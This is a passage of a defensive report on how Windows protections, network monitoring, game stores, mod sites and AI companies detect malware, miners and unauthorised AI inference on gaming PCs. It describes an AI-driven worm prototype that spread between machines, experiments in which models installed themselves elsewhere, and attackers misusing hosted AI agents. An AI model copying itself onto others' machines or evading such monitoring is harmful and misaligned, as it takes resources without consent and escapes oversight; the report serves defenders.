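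The change should make crashes like the one in 2024 rarer, but it probably won't reveal much more about hidden computing. These kinds of events can show that a new program has started, but not what it calculates on the graphics card. Kernel drivers won't disappear, since CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel-level protection. No anti-cheat company is on Microsoft's list of partners.

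### The driver blocklist and memory integrity

Microsoft's main defense against flawed drivers with valid signatures, such as mhyprot2.sys from *Genshin Impact*, is a blocklist of drivers that Windows refuses to load. According to Microsoft, the list covers malicious drivers, drivers with known flaws that could give an attacker kernel privileges, and non-malicious drivers that get around Windows' security rules. The blocklist has been on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11, though the PC's owner can turn it off.

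Windows enforces the list, and Microsoft adds to it cautiously because blocking a driver can break programs that rely on it. Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers* warns that some backup programs might no longer be able to open their backups, because the update blocked psmounterex.sys, a driver they used. The catalogue number for the driver's flaw dates from 2023, so ordinary PCs apparently went more than two years without this protection.

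Microsoft acknowledges that its list of blocked drivers is incomplete. It holds back some blocks that would break working software, and the version it publishes for administrators usually contains more drivers than the one on ordinary PCs. Mondoo's *CVE-2022-50238* reproduces the entry for this difference in the public database of security flaws, where Microsoft says that general users get a smaller list designed for compatibility.

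Microsoft typically updates the list with major releases of Windows, once or twice a year, and occasionally in between. In October 2022 it fixed a problem that had left older versions of Windows with an outdated list. There seem to be no public figures for how many attacks the list has stopped. The list also can't include flaws that defenders don't know about, such as the one the Interlock group exploited in an anti-cheat driver.

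With memory integrity turned on, Windows uses the processor's virtualisation features to create an isolated environment, and checks code from there before letting it run in the kernel. This makes it harder for an intruder who finds a flaw in a driver to run their own code. Turning on memory integrity also enforces the blocklist.

Most new Windows 11 PCs come with memory integrity switched on. Microsoft planned to start turning it on through updates on other eligible PCs in October 2026, along with the isolation feature it needs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026*). Windows first assesses each PC's hardware, compatibility and performance. It leaves memory integrity off if someone has deliberately disabled it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will expand Windows 11 Memory Integrity feature to more PCs*.

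Many of the people who have disabled memory integrity are probably gamers. It slows down games on some PCs, and TechRadar's *Microsoft wants to make Windows 11 'secure by default'* reports complaints that it "wrecks" frame rates. FACEIT also used to tell its players to turn it off. Memory integrity may therefore be least common on PCs with good graphics cards, though no public survey confirms this.

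The blocklist and memory integrity can hamper an intruder who wants kernel access. But they do nothing about a miner or an AI model that runs in user mode, and neither measures the load on the PC.

### Secure Boot and the checks that games require

With Secure Boot, the PC's built-in software checks the signatures of the programs that load Windows before they run, so that malware can't start first and hide from the software that loads later. A security processor can also record what ran during start-up and give a remote server proof of it.

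Game companies use these checks because cheats also benefit from loading early. *Valorant* on Windows 11 and *Battlefield 6* run only with Secure Boot on. A player who might ignore a security warning for years will change a setting that keeps them out of a game.

Microsoft is making such checks easier for developers. Its *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) describes a feature that entered preview on 17 November and is planned for general release in 2027. When the PC starts, Windows checks eight protections, including Secure Boot, memory integrity and the blocking of known flawed drivers. Apps can then check whether all eight are active, identify any that are missing, or request proof backed by the security processor. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) names Battle.net, Blizzard's game launcher, among the apps that will be able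 to read the result.

If popular games start to require all eight checks, players who turned off memory integrity for speed will have to turn it back on or stop playing. That could improve security on gaming PCs more than another automatic update that skips those PCs. But passing the checks shows only that the protections are active. A PC could pass all eight while a mod its owner installed mines cryptocurrency in user mode.

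### Signs on the network

A router or firewall can't inspect the programs on a PC, but malware on the PC can't easily switch it off. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so network monitoring relies mainly on addresses, amounts of data and times.

A miner typically stays connected to its pool and exchanges small messages for as long as it runs. A firewall can look for the usual format of these messages or for the address of a known pool, although no list of pools is complete. A cloud firewall gave the first warning of ROME's mining.

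Relaying is easier to infer from how much data the PC sends and receives. If a customer downloads 1 GB through a player's PC, the PC downloads that gigabyte from a website and uploads it to the customer. Most households download far more than they upload, so a PC whose uploads match its downloads for days is unusual. Someone who streams their games also uploads a lot, but doesn't download a similar amount.

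An AI model has to be copied to the PC before it can run there, and models that can do useful work as agents usually take up several gigabytes. At 100 megabits per second, downloading 4.5 GB takes six minutes and 13.5 GB takes 18. Someone might question a 13.5 GB download from an AI model site on a PC in an accounts department, but on a gaming PC it is smaller than many games, and the owner may well want the model. The experts who told Live Science that large transfers would attract attention were talking about monitored company networks. Once running, the model adds very little traffic.

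### What each activity leaves behind

In the table, "published" means researchers or investigators recorded the signal in a test or a real case. "Inferred" means the signal follows from how the activity works, without a recorded example.

| Activity | Load on the PC | Files and programs | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Very little (inferred) | A program that reads saved passwords, login sessions or wallets (published) | A short upload to an unfamiliar address (inferred) |
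| Mining | Long, heavy load on the processor (published) or graphics card (inferred) | A mining program such as XMRig (published) | Small, regular messages to a pool (published) |
| Traffic relaying | Very little (inferred) | A relay hidden in another program (published) | Uploads that match downloads (inferred) |
| Unauthorised inference | Heavy use of the graphics card and its memory (inferred) | A model file of several gigabytes and software to run it (inferred) | A large download, then small amounts of text (inferred) |

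Every signal of unauthorised model inference is deduced rather than observed. The Palisade and Toronto experiments did involve installing models on other machines, but those machines had no active defences, so the results don't show what a security product would have detected.

### Why a busy graphics card proves little

A graphics card that runs at full load for hours can be a sign of mining or inference, but games, video editing, volunteer computing and programs such as Ollama that let the owner run an AI model at home also load the card heavily. A monitor could ignore any time when a game is open, but it would still flag owners who use AI on their own PCs, because a stranger's model loads the card in the same way as the owner's.

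A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 gaming PCs runs a stranger's model and 1 in 20 runs one for its owner. Among a million PCs, a monitor that flagged every long, heavy load outside games would flag 1,000 intrusions and 50,000 owners, even ignoring video editing and the rest. The share of correct alerts would be:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 50{,}000} \approx 2\%$$

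People who receive 50 false alarms for every real one soon stop reading them. A useful monitor would also have to check how the program arrived and what started it. A model deserves suspicion if it appeared an hour after a new mod and a hidden script starts it whenever the owner is away, but probably not if it's in a folder that the owner created. Behaviour monitoring can collect much of this evidence, but it can't establish whether the owner consented, and sometimes the only way to find out is to ask.

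### The Toronto team's proposed defences

Guan and colleagues, who built the prototype Toronto worm, found its behavior consistent enough for network monitoring to target. Its copies kept in contact over unusual network channels, added their own login keys to machines they had taken over, and reused stolen passwords from one machine to the next.

More than half of the worm's attempts to gain control failed, and failed attacks can leave traces too. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, an analysis by the research and advisory company Forrester, argues that modern security tools could have detected the failures. It concludes that the prototype would probably have been easy to detect in a real company because it moved slowly and lacked mature ways of hiding.

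This judgement is reasonable, but nobody has tested the worm against active defences. Guan and colleagues also warn that criminals could add the concealment that the prototype lacked, so other AI-driven worms may be less noisy.

The worm's slowness may be a more lasting weakness. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model, and the worm took about five days to reach half the 33 machines, or about one every seven hours. WannaCry, which needed no model to plan its attacks, infected hundreds of thousands of machines within days. The slower pace gives defenders more time to respond, though the researchers expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve.

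Their other proposals aim to leave a worm with fewer targets. Organisations could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does, check and install security updates faster, and remove software that a machine doesn't need. They could also adopt "zero trust", which means checking every access request, even from inside the network, and divide the network into segments so a compromised machine can reach only a few others. The prototype's network had no such barriers, and every machine could reach every other, which the researchers describe as a worst case.

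Network segmentation might leave each copy of a worm like this with fewer targets, and it might cut off copies on machines without graphics processors from the model that plans for them. The researchers tested neither effect. Requests to that model could also reveal the worm, since a security camera would not normally keep contacting a workstation with a powerful graphics card.

### A home PC and a company network

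Many of these defences work best when someone reads the alerts. In Microsoft's Notepad example, Defender Antivirus blocked the miner, while Defender for Endpoint, a separate product for organisations, raised an alert. A company's security staff can then investigate how the miner got in and what came with it. A home user may see a message that the threat is gone and not realise that an infostealer from the same download has already copied their passwords.

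Companies can also forbid software that households allow. Microsoft recommends permitting only approved software wherever possible, which is practical on an accountant's laptop but hardly on a PC whose owner tries a new mod every week. But company networks also contain hardware that is useful to intruders, and Forrester warns that intruders could misuse employees' AI-capable PCs if nobody monitors them.

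Most devices behind a home router can reach one another, as on the Toronto network. Few households examine their network traffic. Windows records blocked drivers in a log that most home users will never open.

Security companies make up for some of this by comparing reports from many PCs. Avast found Crackonosh through reports from its customers. When the new Windows driver policy blocks a driver, Microsoft receives diagnostic data, so it could notice a pattern that no single PC owner would. Waxman writes that Microsoft designed the policy using billions of records of drivers loading. Such records can reveal a suspicious driver on thousands of PCs, but not a model that runs in user mode without a driver.

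Owners of home PCs can also notice intrusions because they know how their machines normally behave. A player exposed the mining at ESEA, and others noticed the malicious *Meccha Chameleon* map. Both discoveries depended on a visible sign or on someone curious enough to examine the software, so they don't show how many less obvious intrusions players have missed.

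## What stores, mod sites, code hosts and AI companies can detect

Unlike the owner of a home PC, a store or mod site can examine a file before any player gets it and can remove it for everyone at once. But most of these companies check a product most closely when its maker first submits it, and attackers have changed products later, taken over trusted accounts or put their downloads on other sites.

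### New games on Steam

Before a developer can sell a game on Steam, Valve requires a fee, bank and tax details, and proof of identity. It then runs the game in a "brief review process," partly to check that the game is "not doing anything harmful."

Valve's *Review Process*, a guide for developers, describes how reviewers install each game through Steam on a machine that they wipe between games, play it, and compare it with its store page. They check that the advertised languages and features work and that saved games transfer between two computers. The guide doesn't mention malware scans. Valve may run some without publishing the details, but a playable game that steals passwords could pass every check in the guide. Playing the game also wouldn't reveal a miner like ESEA's, which ran only when the player was away.

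Valve changed its Steam submission process in autumn 2026 because it was receiving many more games. According to GamesRadar+'s *Valve cracks down on Steam game submission process*, developers now have to run their game through Steam for at least five minutes before submitting it, and confirm that they have listed any extra software it needs. These changes should help working games pass the first time, but none is aimed at malware.

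The identity checks did not keep the infected games in the FBI case off Steam. They might have helped investigators afterwards, but public reports don't show whose identity was used for the developer accounts.

### Updates and developer accounts

Valve's guide describes the review of the version a developer submits before release but doesn't cover reviews of later updates. Some of the games in the FBI case became malicious through such updates.

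In 2023, attackers took over several developers' Steam accounts and added malware to games that were already on sale. PC Gamer reported that fewer than 100 users had the games installed at the time, and that Valve warned them by email. Since 24 October 2023, Valve has also required developers to enter a code from a text message before changing the public version of a released game or giving someone else access to the account. The rule doesn't apply to test versions or unreleased games, according to Help Net Security's *Valve introduces SMS-based confirmation to prevent malicious games on Steam* (2023).

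This check would probably have stopped an attacker who had only a developer's password. It is weaker against one who hijacks the developer's phone number, a risk that TechRadar's *Beware of Steam malware* (2023) pointed out. It does not stop a dishonest developer, who receives the code on their own phone. The FBI believes the later campaign began in May 2024, seven months after the rule took effect.

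### The Steam Workshop

Valve's *Steam Workshop* describes two kinds of Workshop that developers can choose between. In a "ready-to-use" Workshop, anyone can upload an item, players can download it "without any curation", and its author can update it at any time. In a curated Workshop, the game's developer approves each item before players can use it. Valve recommends ready-to-use Workshops for games with many mods or maps.

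In a multiplayer game, a player may receive an item without choosing it. Valve suggests that when someone invites friends to a match on a custom map, the game should download the map to the friends' PCs before they join.

The malicious *Meccha Chameleon* map reportedly passed Workshop review despite containing malware. Valve's page describes no review for ready-to-use items, so this may have been an automatic check that the page doesn't mention.

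Valve has used a stricter system for some of its own games. In 2019 it began approving Workshop items for *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, *Dota 2* and *Team Fortress 2* before publication, according to PC Gamer's *Steam Workshop items for CS:GO, Dota 2, and TF2*. MCV's *Steam Workshop submissions now require moderation before they go live* reported that subscribers kept the last approved version while an update waited for approval. This is sensible, because players still have a working item during a delay.

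But Valve designed the system to stop scams that promised free items, and it exempted creators with many subscribers or votes. Such an exemption saves reviewers a lot of work but makes popular creators' accounts more valuable to steal. A queue like Valve's would have held most copies of the *People Playground* mod that spread through players' accounts, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise the malicious code.

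For other games, detection depends largely on someone noticing a problem after publication. Steam's moderators deal with content that users report, and Valve's *Community Moderation* leaves closer supervision to the developer. Developers can ban Workshop items or, like the maker of *People Playground*, switch off their game's whole Workshop.

Reports are most useful for catching malware that does something visible, such as deleting files. The malicious items for Wallpaper Engine were less obvious, and TechSpot's *Cybercriminals have been distributing malware via Steam for a year* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the tens of thousands.

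### CurseForge and Modrinth

When Fractureiser, the self-spreading *Minecraft* malware, appeared in June 2023, CurseForge was already running several antivirus scans on every file. Its staff also reviewed project pages and suspicious files, and users could report mods. CurseForge admits in *Safeguarding our community* that no commercial antivirus product recognised the malware. Modders noticed it first, and within hours some of them had found the server that supplied the rest of the malware and persuaded its hosting company to shut it down. Players downloaded infected files about 6,500 times, on a site that handles tens of millions of downloads a day.

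The attacker had created new accounts and taken over those of an established studio. LinuxSecurity's *Fractureizer Malware Compromises Minecraft Modding Sites and Bukkit Trust* reports that some of the compromised accounts had two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This may not have helped because, according to CurseForge, the Fractureiser malware had infected one of the studio's own devices, and it could steal login sessions that were already open. Steam's rule is better suited to this problem because it requires a code when the developer publishes an update.

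CurseForge has since made its automatic checks much more thorough. Its *Our Mod Approval Process* explains that software converts each *Minecraft* mod back into roughly readable code, rejects files that match known malware, and analyses the rest. CurseForge analyses anything suspicious more deeply, then rejects it or passes it to a person. Its current *Overview* says the company also uses AI to analyse code and refuses ordinary executable files.

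These checks would catch a known copy of Fractureiser and are more likely than the old scans to catch new malware, but CurseForge doesn't publish a detection rate. Its human reviewers still look mainly at the project page, including the description and pictures. A game studio can also choose to have no moderation for its PC game.

Modrinth, another site for *Minecraft* mods, approved a harmless mod that later updates made malicious. According to Modrinth's *Malware Discovery Disclosure* (2024), someone submitted the mod, *Windows Borderless*, on 29 April 2024, and moderators approved it in less than ten hours. On 2 May the author published a version that collected information about the user's PC. Versions that stole passwords and login sessions followed from 4 May.

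A user reported the mod on the morning of 6 May, after apparently losing a Discord account. Moderators looked at it a little over three hours later, saw the malicious code at once and removed the mod within minutes. Nobody had examined the mod's updates before players got them, and people at about 372 internet addresses had downloaded it by the time it was removed.

According to Fen in *Project Review Times*, Modrinth now has its own malware scanner, and a technical moderator reads the code of any project it flags. Fen does not say whether the scanner also checks each later version of an approved mod. In May, Modrinth made smaller changes, which included making a project's moderation status clearer and redesigning the page for reporting problems (Modrinth, *Changelog*, 2026).

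WordPress, which millions of websites run on, has gone further with its plugins, the website equivalent of mods. Since June 2026 it has briefly held every plugin update while several AI models and a malware scanner examine the changes, according to *Automated Security Review*. It blocks updates with a high risk score. *Windows Borderless* called for this control, and Modrinth's moderators found the malware in that case so obvious that an automatic check would probably have caught it. Open VSX, a site for programming extensions, had relied "primarily on post-publication response and investigation" before it announced security improvements in January 2026, according to *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* (Guindon, 2026).

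### GitHub, Hugging Face and YouTube

Code hosts and video sites publish far more than games and mods, and usually let people post without prior approval. But Hugging Face scans every file in its repositories for malware each time someone changes them, according to its *Malware Scanning*. These scans would not have caught the infostealer behind the fake *Roblox* tool that JFrog found, because the Hugging Face page only advertised the tool and the download was elsewhere.

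Scanners can also miss malware that a host does store. Hořejší and Terefos note that security products often overlook programs written in Java, the language of many *Minecraft* mods.

A host can check accounts as well as files. GitHub can check how old the accounts that starred a project are, whether they mostly praise one another, and how fast they create repositories. All these signs were present in the campaign that JFrog found, and they are useful whether people or an AI agent wrote the pages. They are less useful when attackers use old accounts that belonged to real people.

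Much of the YouTube network that Terefos (2025) described for Check Point in *Dissecting YouTube's Malware Distribution Network* worked this way. Some accounts posted videos, others shared download links, and a third group left likes and friendly comments. Most of the accounts were hijacked. One account had about 129,000 subscribers, and its fake offer of Adobe Photoshop drew 291,155 views and 54 positive comments. Terefos could not tell whether the comments came from the network or from viewers who didn't know they had infected themselves.

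Check Point reported more than 3,000 of the network's videos to Google, which owns YouTube, and most of them are now gone. Game cheats were one of the two main lures, though the videos about pirated software had many more views. The network had been active since about 2021, and its output tripled in 2025. Its operators could quickly replace banned accounts, so taking down videos protects the people who would have watched them but does less to stop the operators.

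### WeedHack after its takedown

WeedHack, the malware service for attacking *Minecraft* players, lost its control server and customer dashboard in July 2026. *Fake Minecraft Clients Deliver WeedHack Malware Despite Takedown* (Poireault, 2026) credits McAfee with the takedown. McAfee's report, *WeedHack Returns* (Tyagi, 2026), says the disruption resulted from the company publishing its research.

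In August, Tyagi found many sites still distributing the malware. Discord hosted 49.6 percent of the malicious links, MediaFire 23.4 percent, GitHub 8.2 percent and Dropbox 4.6 percent. The rest led to fake websites, many of which copied the pages of real *Minecraft* tools. McAfee's browser protection had blocked more than 6,300 attempts to reach such sites in a month. Tyagi doesn't say whether the operators had set up a new control server, so it is unclear how much the remaining downloads could do.

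One of the imitated tools had no official website, only pages on GitHub and Modrinth, and the fake site ranked above both in search results. For another tool, the top two Google results led to malware. Even if Modrinth checks every file it hosts, it can't protect a player who never reaches its site. Search engines and file hosts are better placed to act against fake pages.

The table compares the documented failures with the controls that were, or could have been, relevant.

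| Failure | Relevant control | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates to *Windows Borderless*, 2024 | Modrinth's review | It covered only the harmless first version |
| Hijacked Steam developer accounts, 2023 | A code before publishing | Valve had not introduced it yet |
| Hijacked CurseForge accounts, 2023 | Antivirus scans and, reportedly, two-factor login | No |
| Fake pages for *Minecraft* tools, 2026 | Checks by search engines and file hosts | Not reliably, as many links still worked in August |
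| WeedHack's return, 2026 | Shutdown of its control server | Partly, as the dashboard closed but infected downloads remained |

### What AI companies can see

When an agent uses a model hosted by the model's developer, the developer can potentially see the whole operation, because its servers receive the user's instructions and the results of the agent's commands, and produce the model's replies. The developer can link this activity to an account, a payment method and an internet address. It can also use software to look for misuse, have staff investigate, and ban the account.

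OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to write and improve Windows malware, then distributed it through a fake copy of a crosshair tool for video games. The developer had divided the work among many accounts, so OpenAI had to connect them to see the whole project. OpenAI banned the accounts and found no sign that the malware had spread widely.

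Anthropic reported a larger case in November 2025. It had detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims. Monitoring ended the campaign on Anthropic's servers, but only after the group had broken into a few of its targets.

According to Trend Micro, the criminal behind the Gemini CLI botnet of 2026 also used the agent to guess passwords, process stolen data and plan a fraud against elderly people. Trend Micro does not mention Google closing his account or warning anyone, though Google may have done so without Trend Micro knowing. Such misuse is hard to stop partly because professional security testers make many of the same requests, so a company that banned every suspicious user would also ban honest ones.

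Stolen access makes monitoring even harder. If an attacker sends requests through a company's exposed AI server, the AI developer sees them coming from that company's account. The developer may notice a sudden change in how the account is used, but banning the account would also cut off the company.

Once an open-weight model runs on the compromised PC, its developer can't see how it is used. The PC does the inference, so the developer receives no requests and has no account to ban. A site such as Hugging Face may record the download, but a hobbyist's download looks the same. An intruder can then copy the file to other PCs without returning to the site, and nobody can recall it. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the parameters can remove the refusals with further training.

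An agent that combines both kinds of model would remain partly visible to AI companies. For example, if an AI company had hosted the large model that directed the worm in Anthropic's test, the company could have read the agent's plans for each new device. AI companies probably have the best chance of detecting the malware while someone is building it or infecting the first machines, when a strong hosted model is most useful.

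### The cost of stricter review

Stricter review burdens honest developers and modders mainly by making them wait. Modrinth receives hundreds of projects a day and aims to review them within two days, but Fen reports that waits have averaged two to four weeks while the site trains new moderators. A project that the scanner flags may wait considerably longer. CurseForge's *Moderation as a Service* promises game studios a decision on new mods within 24 hours. But CurseForge acknowledges that its stricter process has produced more false alarms, so more modders have to wait for a person to clear a harmless file.

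A large studio can plan around a review delay more easily than a small one. Notebookcheck reports that the developer of *Red Flag* uploaded a demo on the morning of a Steam festival's deadline, not knowing that reviews can take five to seven days. Steam's support staff passed on an urgent request within hours, on a weekend.

Valve's text-message rule takes less time but is still a nuisance. Palumbo's *Steam Adds Security Layer for Devs After Some Had Their Accounts Compromised* reports that developers can no longer use Steam's command-line tool to make an update public, which is awkward for anyone who had automated the process. GGRecon's *Valve ups Steam security following malware hacks* reports that many developers would have preferred email or another form of authentication to giving Valve a phone number. Valve called the extra friction a "necessary tradeoff", according to Rock Paper Shotgun's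 *Valve upgrades Steam's security after several games are hacked* (2023). An authenticator app would have addressed much of the objection and avoided the risk of phone-number hijacking.

After Fractureiser, members of the *Minecraft* community discussed much stronger measures. *Fractureiser Attack on Minecraft mods*, from a project at the Swedish university KTH, lists three of them: compulsory two-factor authentication, digital signatures, and having CurseForge build each mod from its source code. Building mods from source would let anyone compare a mod with its published code, but CurseForge would have to pay for the computers, and beginners would have more to learn before they could share anything. Many modders are unpaid hobbyists, and some would presumably give up.

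Holding updates can also make players less safe. If Steam had held the *Meccha Chameleon* developers' same-day fix for a week, players would have been exposed for a week longer.

Short automatic checks on updates, with human review only for suspicious ones, therefore seem a better use of effort than fully reviewing every update. Sites could start with updates that contain code, and should include those from popular creators, whose accounts can spread malware fastest. These checks would still miss well-disguised malware and would not address fake pages elsewhere.

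### Who has to warn the others

Stores and mod sites seem to have no general legal duty to warn their competitors about malware. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires many online marketplaces to report significant incidents to national authorities, and sometimes to their users, but lets companies choose whether to warn each other. AI companies can also choose whether to tell GitHub or Steam about a suspicious user.

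In practice, warnings have come from whoever found the malware. Check Point reported the YouTube videos to Google, and modders alerted both CurseForge and the company that hosted Fractureiser's server. CurseForge released its detection tools publicly, which also helped players who used other sites.

In 2024, after the *Windows Borderless* case, Modrinth was developing a service for *Minecraft* launchers, the programs players use to install and start the game. Launchers could use it to check players' files against Modrinth's list of known malware, then warn players about mods from any site, including mods installed months earlier. But launcher makers would have to choose to use the service, and it could recognise only malware that someone had already found.
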